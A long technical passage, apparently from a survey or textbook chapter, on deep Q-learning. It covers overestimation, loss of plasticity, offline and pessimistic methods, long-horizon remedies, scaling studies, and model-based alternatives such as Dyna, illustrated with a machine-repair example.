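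Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates, A and B. After each step, the agent updates one of them at random. To update A, it finds the next action with the highest value in A, but takes that action's value from B for the target. If the errors in A and B are independent, an action that looks good in A by luck is no more likely to be overestimated in B. In the example with ten worthless actions, the average target is then exactly 0.

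Double Q-learning replaces one bias with another when the actions differ in value. Suppose one action is worth 1, another is worth 0, and the errors again have standard deviation 1. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20. With Double Q-learning, A prefers the worse action 24% of the time, so the value from B averages 0.76. The two estimates are about equally far from the true value of 1, but an estimate that is too low makes the agent less likely to choose an action, while one that is too high makes it more likely.

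In a deep Q-network, the current weights usually choose the action and the frozen copy evaluates it. The two share most of their training, so their errors are not independent and the correction is only partial. Van Hasselt and colleagues also tested a version with the roles reversed, to separate this effect from that of the target network.

| Target | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| plain Q-learning | 61% |
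| overestimation correction without a frozen evaluator | 33% |
| Double Q-learning with a frozen evaluator | about 10% |

So the correction alone roughly halved the rate. A target network without the correction was also among the most stable versions, and Double Q-learning's rate still rose from 2% to 23% under strong prioritisation. These figures measure how sensible the values were, and more sensible values did not always lead to better play.

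Many robot-control programs use a more cautious method, training two networks and taking the lower of their two estimates. If the two networks have independent errors of the kind above, this estimate is too low by 0.56 on average.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe another source of overestimation. Suppose moving left earns a reward of 1. The next screen looks almost the same, so the network also raises its estimate for moving left there. Left then has the highest value on that screen, which raises the target further. If this continued with γ at 0.99, a single reward of 1 could inflate the estimate towards 100. In the Atari game Alien, the highest-valued next action was the same as the previous one far more often than expected by chance. But players have good reasons to keep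 moving in one direction, so this repetition alone doesn't show that the values were too high.

### Networks that stop learning

In Q-learning, unlike in supervised learning, the training targets change as the value estimates improve. A network that has to fit one set of targets after another can gradually lose its ability to fit new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity.

Agents tend to overfit their early experience, which Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues called the primacy bias. In 2022 they demonstrated it by updating an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 steps of experience and then letting it train normally. The agent still had trouble learning after hundreds of thousands of new steps. Others have found that many of a network's units become inactive during training, or that its middle layers distinguish fewer inputs over time. Chen and colleagues report that a few weights can grow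 very large while most hardly change, particularly when the agent reuses each step of experience many times.

The remedies are rather blunt. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset part of the network and let it relearn from the replay buffer. Resets can erase useful learning, so later methods reset only the inactive units, or shrink all the weights and add a little noise.

The cause of this loss of plasticity is not settled. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two mechanisms from theory and proposes a simple change to how training weights its samples. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) still describes the causal mechanisms as not clearly identified. It reports the same loss in an on-policy policy-gradient method, where the extent depended strongly on how random the policy was.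 Bootstrapping from old, off-policy data therefore can't be the whole explanation.

### Actions missing from the log

Offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, with no new trials. Hospitals, for example, have years of treatment records but can't let a program experiment on patients.

Learning from a log is attractive because it can produce a better policy than anyone followed. Suppose two crews take turns at random with the machine in the original repair problem, and one always runs it while the other always repairs it. Neither crew does well, but the log covers all four pairs of state and action, so Q-learning on the log can find the best policy, which is to run good machines like the first crew and repair worn ones like the second. An agent that only imitated the log could not do this.

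Suppose the log comes from a workshop that already follows the best policy, and the machine has an overdrive setting that nobody has used because it would wreck the machine. The network still estimates a value for overdrive. If that estimate is 35 for a good machine, it becomes the maximum, and the target for repairing a worn machine becomes −4 + 0.8 × 35 = 24 instead of 20. The estimate for running a good machine rises from 30 to 33.6. The values of the logged actions are then wrong too, even though every entry in the log is correct.

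An agent that could act would try an untested action and correct its estimate from the result. An offline agent keeps its guess, and the more untried actions there are, the more likely it is that at least one guess is far too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the overestimation problem with an additional difficulty, since the action that the maximum selects may not be in the data. Achiam and colleagues explain how this can lead to divergence. When the network raises its estimates for actions in the log, it also raises its estimates for missing actions, and these higher estimates then enter the next targets.

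According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two ideas dominate the field. One is to keep the learned policy close to the policy that produced the log. The agent usually has to estimate that policy first, by supervised learning. The other, pessimism, is to give low values to actions with little evidence.

### Conservative and implicit Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the best-known pessimistic method. Each update has the following steps:

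1. Draw a batch of steps from the log and calculate the usual squared TD errors.
2. For each state in the batch, calculate log Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over all actions. This is a smooth version of the maximum.
3. Subtract the estimate for the action that the log contains. The result is a penalty, which is large when some other action has a higher estimate.
4. Multiply the penalty by a chosen weight, add it to the TD errors, and adjust the network to reduce the total.

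For the good machine, with estimates of 35 for overdrive, 30 for running and 20 for repairing, the smooth maximum is 35.01 and the penalty is 5.01. Reducing the penalty lowers the estimate for overdrive and raises the estimate for running by almost equal amounts. Once the estimate for running leads by 5, this effect is less than 1% of its full strength.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough weight on the penalty, the estimated value of the learned policy is on average no higher than its true value. But the penalty lowers the estimates of good untried actions as well as bad ones. If the log came from a workshop that never repaired anything, the method would also lower the estimate for repairs, and the workshop would keep earning 23.3 instead of 30.

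Implicit Q-learning, which Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues published in 2021, never uses the value of an action outside the log. It trains one function for action values and another for the state value V(s). V(s) is fitted to the values of logged actions, with values above V weighted more heavily than values below it. Suppose the log contains equal numbers of runs and repairs of worn machines, and running is worth 18 while repairing is worth 20. With weights of 0.9 for values above V and 0.1 for values below, V is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 18 = 19.8, close to the value of repairing.

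The method then fits the action values to the target r + γV(s′) with equal weights. This separate step matters when outcomes are random. Running a good machine gives a target of 34 or 26 by chance. Equal weights give 30, the correct average, while the unequal weights would give 33.2. The method therefore favours better actions without also favouring lucky outcomes.

In the last stage, the agent learns a policy by imitating the logged actions, weighting each one by exp(β(Q − V)). With β = 3, the policy repairs a worn machine more than 99% of the time, compared with half the time in the log.

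Kostrikov and colleagues compared these methods on standard sets of logs from simulated robots. Nine tasks involve running, and in the other six a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. The maze logs contain few complete routes, so the agent has to join parts of routes. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches an expert in the running tasks or success on every attempt in the mazes.

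| Method | Running tasks, average | Maze tasks, average |
|---|---|---|
| imitate the whole log | 51.9 | 16.7 |
| imitate the best tenth of the log | 74.0 | 22.4 |
| conservative Q-learning | 77.6 | 50.6 |
| implicit Q-learning | 76.9 | 63.0 |

On the running tasks, learning values works little better than copying the best examples. It works clearly better in the mazes, where no logged attempt shows the whole solution. The comparison comes from the developers of implicit Q-learning, who had an interest in the result, but the maze result is unsurprising because the method is built to recombine logged actions.

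### The theory of pessimism

Suppose an offline agent must choose once between two actions. The log contains 1,000 trials of A with an average reward of 5, and four trials of B with an average of 6. Individual rewards have a standard deviation of 2. An agent that compares only the averages picks B. A pessimistic agent subtracts two standard errors from each average, which leaves 4.87 for A and 4 for B, and picks A.

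To see why this rule works, suppose each penalty is at least as large as the error in its estimate, so that no reduced estimate is above the true value. The chosen action is then worth at least its own reduced estimate, which is at least the reduced estimate of the best action. The best action's reduced estimate is at most two penalties below its true value. So the agent loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, even if the log covers the other actions poorly.

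An offline agent can't correct an overrated action by trying it, so it should lower its value estimates for actions it is uncertain about, whereas an exploration bonus raises them. The agent may then pass up some good actions, but it is less likely to choose an action whose value it has overestimated.

The same reasoning applies to sequences of decisions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the transition probabilities from the log and lowers the value of each state-action pair according to how uncertain its estimate is. Shi, Li and colleagues, in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put the penalty into the Q-learning update, so the agent does not need to estimate the dynamics. In both cases, pessimism means the log only has to cover the states and actions that the best policy reaches, whereas the usual guarantees require a log that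 covers every state and action.

With a table, the penalty is easy to calculate because the agent can count how often each state-action pair occurs. A neural network has no such counts, so conservative Q-learning uses a rough substitute for this penalty. Pessimism also doesn't help when the formula for the values can't represent its own targets, so the earlier negative results for learning from a log still apply.

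### Offline learning in 2026

Pessimism remains the main principle of offline reinforcement learning, but some researchers now question the problem it was designed for. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces pessimism to the assumption that an agent learns once from the log and then follows a fixed policy. Avoiding every unfamiliar action makes sense under that assumption. But if the agent can keep learning after deployment, the log is only a starting point, and too much caution keeps the agent from discovering what the log left out.

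*Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports that performance usually collapses when an agent trained offline begins to learn from its own actions, because the new data differ so much from the logged data it was trained on. If the agent's values for unfamiliar actions were deliberately set too low, they also give it little help in choosing which of those actions to try.

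Combining logged and new experience is getting the most practical use in robotics, because robot trials are slow and people can supply examples by remote control. *ROVE* (2026), which presents a method for humanoid robots, cites recent systems that do this on real machines using implicit Q-learning or a variant of it. ROVE learns only state values, so it can use videos of people doing a task as well as the robot's own attempts and the moments when a person took over. Its estimates are optimistic, unlike the cautious ones of conservative Q-learning, but people step in when the robot goes wrong, so it can get corrections that a purely offline agent never receives.

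## Long horizons and larger scale

Developers of language models can forecast how much a model will improve with more data, a larger network and more computing power. In a 2025 blog post, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park distinguished two ways a reinforcement learning method can improve with scale. A method scales in width if one larger network can learn more tasks of similar difficulty, and earlier studies had shown that this is possible. It scales in depth if more data and computation let it solve harder tasks, with longer chains of decisions. Park believed that Q-learning did not yet scale in depth, at least beyond about 100 meaningful decisions.

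### Why errors grow with the horizon

In Q-learning, the target for one state contains the network's own estimate for the next state, so an error in the estimate for a late state becomes part of the target for an earlier one. When a language model learns to predict the next word, its targets come from existing text, so a bad prediction for one word doesn't change the targets for the others.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, with no discounting, and the network's estimate is always 0.1 above its target. One step from the goal, the estimate is 0.1 too high. Two steps away, the target is itself 0.1 too high, so the estimate is 0.2 too high. At 1,000 steps, the error is 100. Discounting limits the total error to the error per step times 1/(1 − γ). That limit is 0.5 with the repair problem's γ of 0.8, 10 when γ is 0.99, and 100 when it is 0.999. Park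 thinks this build-up is the main reason practitioners almost never set γ above 0.999.

The accumulated error would be harmless if it raised every estimate by the same amount. But it grows with the distance to the goal, while a wasted step lowers the robot's return by 1 at any distance. Far from the goal, even small differences in the error between actions can outweigh the difference in value between a good action and a bad one.

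Errors in random directions partly cancel. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) proves a bound for a simplified, linear version of the update. If γ is 0.99 and each round adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the typical size of the final error is at most 7.1, compared with 100 for errors of size 1 that all point the same way. But taking the maximum of noisy estimates produces errors that mostly point the same way.

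Park also observed that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, from Go to language models, did not depend on one-step TD learning. This is weak evidence, since it may partly reflect which methods received the most money and effort, and the experiments are more informative.

### A billion recorded steps

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tests offline methods on four simulated robot tasks that no such method was known to have solved. In one, a robot arm moves eight cubes into a given arrangement. In two others, the arm presses buttons to solve the puzzle Lights Out, on a grid of 4 by 5 or 4 by 6. In the last, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. In every task, the agent must reach whatever goal it is given, and the reward indicates only whether it has done so.

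The logs came from scripted robots that wandered through the maze, moved random cubes or pressed random buttons. The largest logs had a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual number. In the cube and puzzle tasks, these logs contained about a million separate recordings.

The researchers tried to remove every other difficulty. The agents received exact positions instead of camera images and did not have to explore, and the researchers dropped goals that might have required generalising beyond the log. To check that the scripts produced useful data, they ran the same methods on versions of the tasks with fewer objects, which the methods could solve.

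They tested four methods: imitation, implicit Q-learning, an actor-critic method that maximises learned action values while staying close to the logged actions, and a contrastive method that learns which goals tend to follow an action, without using TD targets. They trained each method for five million updates on logs of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. All four methods failed completely on the eight cubes. On the other three tasks, success often levelled off far below 100% as the logs grew. The contrastive method did much better than the others in the maze. This fits Park's explanation, because the contrastive method does not bootstrap.

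The researchers made the actor-critic method's network up to 35 times larger, and the largest version, with 591 million parameters, took eight days to train. This helped on some tasks, but performance often still plateaued and sometimes fell. In nine further sets of experiments, they varied such things as the network design, learning rate and batch size, but no change helped across all tasks. An even larger network with a lower learning rate might have done better, but they didn't have the resources to try it.

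### Similar TD errors, different values

To test whether the horizon was the cause, Park and colleagues used a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states. The agent received a reward of −1 at every step until it reached the end. The data covered all the states evenly, so the agent did not need to explore and only had to memorise the right action in each state.

One experiment compared two deep Q-networks, one with one-step targets and one that added up 64 real rewards before using an estimate. The data were chosen so that both had the same correct answer. In the longest combination lock, an error at the end has to pass through about 4,096 targets to reach the start with one-step learning, but only 64 with 64-step learning.

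As the lock got longer, the one-step network's performance fell faster than the 64-step network's. The two networks had similar TD errors, so each fitted its own targets about equally well. But the one-step network's estimates were much further from the true values, and the errors were larger in states further from the end. For example, if every estimate were 0.1 above its target, the TD error would be 0.1 everywhere for both networks, but the value of the first state would be wrong by about 410 with one-step learning and by 6.4 with 64-step learning.

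Enlarging the one-step network, lowering its learning rate or updating its target network more slowly gave little or no improvement. Park and colleagues concede that some extreme setting might still work, and claim only that one-step learning scales badly with the horizon.

### What shortening the horizon achieved

On the robot tasks, the researchers added n-step returns to the actor-critic method and changed nothing else. Performance improved substantially on many tasks, and the longer returns raised final performance as well as speeding up learning.

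A second change shortened the policy's horizon instead. Even with perfect values, a network has to learn which movement to make now for every possible distant goal, and in a maze that rule is complicated. A hierarchical policy splits it into two simpler rules, with one network picking a nearby subgoal and another picking the actions that lead to it. This helped on a different set of tasks. On the eight cubes, the methods succeeded only with a hierarchy.

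The researchers combined both changes in a method called SHARSA. One network, trained by imitation, proposes several subgoals that seem reachable in n steps, based on the logged data. A value function, trained with SARSA on jumps of n steps, picks the best subgoal, and a second imitation network chooses the actions to reach it. SHARSA was the only method that made real progress on all four tasks.

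It did not master all four, and more data did not always improve its success. Park and colleagues also note that a two-level hierarchy reduces the build-up of errors but does not eliminate it. With jumps of 50 steps, a task of 5,000 steps still needs a chain of 100 estimates, and the chain grows in proportion to the length of the task. Methods of this kind also assume that the logged behaviour is nearly optimal within each short stretch, because the n-step return includes whatever the logged agent did there.

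### Action chunks

Researchers proposed several ways around these limits in 2025 and 2026. In one, the agent commits to a chunk of h actions at once and learns the value of the whole sequence. The target is the discounted sum of h real rewards plus γʰ times the value of the next chunk. In an n-step return, a poor later action lowers the estimated value of a good first action. Action chunking avoids this because it estimates the value of the whole logged sequence.

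A constant error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γʰ) instead of 1/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99 and h is 10, the factor falls from 100 to about 10.5.

But the agent can't react to anything that happens during a chunk. Suppose the workshop has to plan two periods at a time. Its best plan is to run a good machine twice, and to repair a worn machine and then run it. A good machine is then worth 28.7 instead of 30, and a worn one 19.4 instead of 20, because a machine that wears out in the first period of a chunk stays worn for the second. More data can't remove this loss. In an environment without chance, an agent can plan its actions in advance without losing any value.

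Song and colleagues tried to combine the benefits of learning from chunks and from single steps. They train one value function on each and add a penalty that pulls the single-step values towards the chunk values. The agent acts on the single-step values, so it can still react at every step. They proved that, with the right penalty weight, their error bound is tighter than the bound for chunks alone. It is also tighter than the bound for single steps if an extra condition on how sharply the update curves holds. In practice, the weight matters a great deal, and they had to tune it.

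They tested the method on robot tasks with logs of the usual size. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

| Method | Handling objects | Moving through mazes |
|---|---|---|
| single steps | 38 | 49 |
| n-step returns | 35 | 24 |
| action chunks | 57 | 8 |
| chunks, with values learned as in implicit Q-learning | 71 | 37 |
| long chunks for values, shorter ones for the policy | 46 | 58 |
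| single steps guided by chunks | 76 | 35 |

Guidance from chunks gave the best average result on the object-handling tasks, although another chunking method beat it on two of the six task groups. In the mazes, guidance from chunks did worse than plain single-step learning. Song and colleagues report this as a negative result. They think chunk policies are hard to learn there because a walking robot needs to react quickly, and that the poor chunk values then make the single-step values worse. The best method in the mazes used chunks only to learn values and chose its actions one at a time.

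### Using the log as a bound

Another remedy relies on the fact that the best policy must do at least as well, on average, as an agent that copies the log for several steps and then acts optimally. A logged sequence therefore sets a minimum for the value of its first action. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) adds a penalty to the usual TD error whenever an estimate is below this minimum.

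In the earlier example of a needless second repair, the two-step return was 12 for a repair worth 20. An n-step method would pull a correct estimate of 20 down to 12. The inequality only requires the estimate to be at least 12, so it leaves 20 unchanged and would raise an estimate of 9.

A second penalty lowers estimates that are too high. If the rewards collected between an earlier state and a later one, plus the estimate for the later state, exceed the best value at the earlier state, the later estimate must be too high. Both penalties use values already calculated for the TD errors, so they slowed training by only about 5%.

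The inequality holds for averages, but the program applies it to single sequences. Suppose a good machine stays good through two periods of running. The two-step return is 10 + 8 + 0.64 × 30 = 37.2, so the first penalty pushes a correct estimate of 30 upwards. The second penalty wrongly pushes the later estimate down, because one good period followed by a value of 30 gives 34, more than the best value at the start. The method is free of this bias only if the environment involves no chance. Abraham and colleagues proved an upper bound on the bias that does not depend on the horizon, and in tests with random noise added to the robot's actions, their method always matched or beat one-step learning.

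On the giant maze, which can take thousands of steps, the differences were large:

| Method | Average success over five goals |
|---|---|
| one-step targets | 0% |
| 4-step returns (the best n-step setting) | 38.4% |
| 64-step returns | 6.1% |
| inequalities over 64 steps | 75.7% |

Rewards in this task are −1 or 0, so no true value can be positive, but the average estimate became positive in 14 of 15 runs of one-step learning and grew past 900. With the inequalities, the averages stayed in the possible range. In the n-step results, a longer return was not always better, because by 64 steps the harm from poor logged actions outweighed the benefit of a shorter chain.

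### Divide and conquer

The remedies so far mostly shorten the chain of estimates by a constant factor. Divide-and-conquer methods are meant to make the chain grow only with the logarithm of the horizon. They apply to tasks where the agent has to reach a goal state and a state's value is γ raised to the number of steps to the goal.

If the shortest route from s to g passes through w, the value of the whole route is the value of going from s to w times the value of going from w to g. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a 100-step route has a value of 0.366, the product of two 50-step values of 0.605. An agent that knows the values of single steps can compute the values of two-step routes, then four-step routes, and so on. It reaches 1,024 steps in ten rounds, while one-step learning needs about a thousand rounds.

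The idea goes back to the 1990s, but a program that chooses the best w among all states tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. *Transitive RL* (2025), by Park and three others, made the idea practical for robots by choosing w only from states on the same logged route and replacing the maximum with an average weighted toward higher values.

*Transitive RL* picks the waypoint w at random and learns the values in no particular order, so it may estimate the value of a long route from parts whose values it has not yet learned. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) splits each logged route at its midpoint, keeps splitting the halves down to single steps, and trains the values from the shortest pieces up. At each level the target is the product of the two halves' values, with no maximum over waypoints, so the method cannot pick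 an overrated one. This product reflects the length of the logged route, which may be a detour, so a second objective uses n-step returns to find shortcuts between routes.

The order of learning mattered greatly on the giant maze, where success fell from 93% to 18% when training started with the longest pieces. On the combination lock, the error in the method's values stayed fairly flat as the lock grew from 256 to 2,048 states, but the error rose quickly for n-step learning and for an n-step version of *Transitive RL*.

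Jeon and Lee also compared many methods on Park and colleagues' four tasks and on a fifth task with four cubes. The log for the four-cube task had 100 million transitions, and the other logs had a billion each. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Task | One-step TD | n-step TD | SHARSA | *Transitive RL* | Jeon and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| giant maze | 3 | 78 | 42 | 79 | 93 |
| puzzle, 4 by 5 | 19 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 100 |
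| puzzle, 4 by 6 | 13 | 53 | 55 | 51 | 87 |
| four cubes | 20 | 21 | 74 | 0 | 37 |
| eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 5 |

The maze and puzzle results strongly support Park's diagnosis, since the same billion transitions that left one-step learning below 20% were enough to reach 87% or more. As Jeon and Lee note, though, the cube tasks have shorter horizons than the giant maze, so the horizon can't be the only difficulty. The best method on the cubes is the one with a hierarchy. I suspect much of the remaining problem lies in the policy, because in Park and colleagues' experiments a hierarchy helped with the eight cubes even under pure imitation, without any learned values.

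The table is not a ranking of all the remedies, because the researchers used different logs and rules. For example, Abraham and colleagues let their agents practise after learning from the log, and their best n-step method reached 38% in the giant maze, compared with 78% in the table.

### When routes depend on luck

Divide-and-conquer methods assume that the environment is deterministic. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can overestimate values when it is not. Suppose a teleporter sends the agent with equal probability to A, one step from the goal, or to B, ten steps from it. The log contains the route through A, so the method treats that route as one the agent can choose. It gives the start a value of 0.99² = 0.980, as if the goal were always two steps away. The true value, averaged over both outcomes, is 0.938, equivalent to about 6.4 steps. More data does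 not correct the error, because the method converges to the value of the luckiest route.

*Transitive RL* also never updates a start-goal pair unless a single logged route connects the two. Chowdhury and colleagues address both problems by also drawing goals from other routes and giving them ordinary one-step TD targets. These targets need no waypoint, and over many samples they average the good and bad outcomes. Where both kinds of target exist, the program takes the larger. Taking the larger can't correct an overestimate, so the correction has to come from the goals on other routes, helped by weights that count a goal for less if the agent reached it by luck.

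With these changes, average success rose from 33% to 42% on tasks with random teleporters, and from 10% to 35% on tasks where the agent has to join short logged routes. On ten standard tasks without randomness, it rose from 55% to 73%. The improved method still fails more often than not when chance is involved. For pairs without a shared route, it also relies again on one-step learning, which brings back the long chain of estimates that divide and conquer was meant to avoid.

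### Scaling rules for value-based methods

Despite the failures on long tasks, extra resources can still be useful, and their effect within a given task can be quite predictable. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025), Rybkin and colleagues studied the updates-to-data ratio, the number of training updates for each new step of experience. The first deep Q-networks made one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. With a higher ratio, an agent learns more from each step, which is valuable for a real robot, but the best values of other settings change. They found that the batch size (the number of samples per update) and the learning rate should both be inversely proportional to the ratio, so going from one update per step to four means dividing both by four.

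*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025), by Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, extended these rules to network size and the amount of data, so an engineer can estimate how to divide a budget between them. In some environments, several quite different divisions worked about equally well. The study covers only simulated robot tasks, and it shows how to allocate resources for a task the method can already learn, not how to extend the method to tasks with much longer horizons.

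Abraham and colleagues, citing Fu and colleagues, note that increasing the batch size beyond some point often makes TD learning worse, possibly because the network overfits to inaccurate targets. When Abraham and colleagues lengthened the logged sequences in their own method instead of enlarging the batch, success kept rising up to the longest length they tried.

### Treating values as categories

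Deep Q-networks usually minimise the squared gap between the estimated value and its target. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay et al., 2024) replaces this regression with classification, which large networks are known to handle well.

The designer divides the range of possible values into bins, and the network predicts a probability for each. In a simple version with bins at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, a target of 26 becomes a probability of 40% for 20 and 60% for 30. The network learns to match these probabilities using the same loss that trains language models to predict the next word. Its value estimate is the average of the bin values, weighted by their probabilities. The researchers mainly favour a smoother version that spreads the target over several neighbouring bins. They tested the approach on Atari games, robot manipulation, chess and the word game Wordle, and found that it improved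 performance and made larger networks more useful.

A classification loss makes it easier to learn from a noisy or shifting target, but the target contains an estimate, so errors can still pass back from state to state. SHARSA and Jeon and Lee's method both use a classification loss and still needed a shorter horizon.

### Larger networks on Atari

Enlarging a deep Q-network often makes it worse. Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF), an agent from 2023, was an exception because it combined a large network with several safeguards, including periodic resets and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, tried to enlarge BBF further, using 26 Atari games with about two hours of play each. As before, a score of 0 means random play and 1 means human level. The average excludes the highest and lowest quarters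 of the runs.

| Agent | Parameters | Score | Computing time relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| BBF with a wider network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14 |
| five BBF networks, averaged | 195 million | 0.96 | 8 |

The extra parameters improved performance when they were split among separate networks but reduced it when they were all in one. Averaging the networks' estimates reduces the noise that raises the maximum in the target. In the earlier example of ten worthless actions, averaging five independent networks would lower the expected highest estimate from 1.54 to 0.69. The benefit is smaller in practice because the networks learn from much of the same experience. The gain over BBF was modest, with higher scores on 15 of the 26 games. To save computing time, the researchers updated the networks less often than BBF's developers recommend.

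Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a deep Q-network improved with wider layers if they changed the learning objective. Their agent uses 16-step returns and corrects them for poor actions along the way and for luck.

In the repair problem, a needless repair of a good machine is worth 20, which is 10 less than the best action. The return of 12 from two repairs in a row includes this loss, discounted to 8. To correct for the poor action, the agent adds the 8 back and gets 20, the true value of the first repair. The agent also corrects for luck by subtracting or adding 4 when running a good machine gives a target of 34 or 26 instead of 30. This correction requires some knowledge of the transition probabilities, so the agent learns a small model of them, though it doesn't use the model to plan.

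On 47 Atari games, a version with layers twice as wide as the basic network matched Rainbow, a well-known improved deep Q-network, using a tenth of the training frames. Wider versions did better still. A version four times as wide scored 2.79 on the same scale, and the researchers then removed its components one at a time. Without the correction for luck, the score fell to 1.75. Even on Atari, the largest loss came from going back to a chain of one-step estimates, which lowered the score to 1.05.

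### Google DeepMind's scaling laws

In October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, which gives the most complete scaling laws so far for reinforcement learning from scratch. They used A2C, an actor-critic method, rather than Q-learning. A2C adjusts a policy directly and uses learned state values to judge its actions. They trained it on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of survival and exploration, both of which generate new levels automatically.

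They fitted their laws to small training runs and then checked them on larger ones. In both games, the best network size grew roughly as the available computation to the power 0.43. With ten times as much computation, the best network therefore takes about 2.7 times as much computation to run and trains on about 3.7 times as much play.

Average score was hard to predict because rewards don't rise smoothly as an agent learns. The researchers instead had pairs of agents play the same levels separately, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and used the results to give every agent an Elo rating, as in chess. In Craftax, the rating rose by about 224 points for each tenfold increase in computation, so an agent with ten times the computation of another beats it on about 78% of levels.

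For a run with ten times more computation than any used to fit the trend, the predicted ratings were off by about 40 points. With a hundred times more, they were about 80 points too high in both games, so the improvement had begun to fall behind the trend. The largest Craftax agent still earned 54.0% of the maximum score, while the best earlier published agent earned 20.6%. But it trained on 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent.

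At smaller budgets in Craftax, a larger network started ahead of a smaller one, fell behind, and later retook the lead. The researchers think this happened because the agents first learned to fight, then stopped fighting when they learned to enter the dungeon, which earned more reward. Replacing one skill with another doesn't need a larger network, and the smaller network could train on more gameplay for the same computation. The researchers doubt that a single law can hold for every environment, and they leave open whether value-based methods would follow the laws they found.

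## Alternatives to learning action values without a model

The agents in Google DeepMind's scaling study learned a policy directly. They could train for 135 billion frames only because someone had already programmed the game. Q-learning agents usually train inside such a program too. An engineer therefore has to decide whether the agent should use a model of its environment, and whether it should learn action values or a policy.

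### What counts as a model

*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) defines a model as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state. The paper calls any computation that improves an agent's predictions or behaviour without new data "planning", and updates from new experience "learning". In these terms, a learning algorithm is model-free if it works only from outcomes that have occurred and never calculates what would follow an action.

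An agent with a replay buffer barely meets this definition. In the repair problem, Q-learning learned from six steps: three runs of a good machine (one of which left it good), one run of a worn machine and two repairs of a worn one. After one pass, the agent valued a good machine at 9.15 and a worn one at 2.16. If it goes over the same six steps repeatedly with shrinking step sizes, the estimates settle at 25.7 and 16.5, much closer to the true 30 and 20. A planner would get these final estimates by counting the outcomes and assuming that a good machine stays good one time in three. The replaying agent never calculates that probability, but its buffer holds the outcomes that determine it.

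Replay therefore works like an accurate model of the states and actions in the buffer, as van Hasselt and colleagues point out. They note that the deep Q-network even fits their general recipe for model-based learning, if one stretches "model" to include the buffer. But the buffer has no data on actions the agent has never tried, and it can return only the next states it has recorded.

A Q-learner that trains in a simulator is another borderline case. The algorithm is model-free because it uses only the steps that the simulator returns. But the simulator is a full model, and the agent can sample from its transition probabilities as often as needed, even if nobody can write them down. "Model-free" describes what the algorithm uses and doesn't imply that the project could have succeeded without a model.

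Most of the famous successes of reinforcement learning needed a simulator. TD-Gammon trained in a program that implemented the rules of backgammon, and the deep Q-network trained in an Atari emulator. Rawat calls this "simulator omnipotence", because the researchers control the process that produces the data and can generate millions of histories at almost no cost. Methods that learn as slowly as Q-learning are often feasible only under these conditions.

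Some businesses can build a simulator from their own records. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that reorders stock for Tmall, an online marketplace owned by Alibaba. The paper calls its methods model-free because they never learn how demand changes, but they train by replaying past demand through a formula in which tomorrow's stock is today's stock, minus sales, plus deliveries. If customers would have wanted the same goods whatever the warehouse had ordered, the formula shows what would have happened with any other order. The simulation is less reliable for days when a product sold out, because Alibaba has to estimate the missing demand from the time it sold out.

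China Lodging Group, a hotel chain in Rawat's survey, had no simulator it could trust, so its agent learned from real bookings. In each of ten booking periods, the agent chose an average discount of 10%, 20% or 30% based on the revenue per room so far, rounded to one of eleven levels. That makes 330 action values, few enough to estimate by averaging returns.

### Dyna

An agent without a simulator can build one from its own experience. Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presented a design called Dyna that learns from real and imagined steps in the same way. The Q-learning version repeats this loop:

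1. Take a real action and observe the reward and the next state.
2. Update the action value by Q-learning.
3. Add the observation to the model.
4. Pick a state and an action, get a reward and a next state from the model, and apply the same Q-learning update. Do this k times before the next real action.

Suppose the workshop's agent has just finished its six real steps, with a step size of 0.5. It first imagines running a good machine that wears out. The target is 10 + 0.8 × 2.16 = 11.73, so the estimate for running a good machine rises from 9.15 to 10.44. It then imagines repairing a worn machine. The target is −4 + 0.8 × 10.44 = 4.35, so the estimate for repairing rises from 2.16 to 3.26. Neither imagined step costs the workshop anything. With many more imagined steps and shrinking step sizes, the estimates approach 25.7 and 16.5, as they did with replay.

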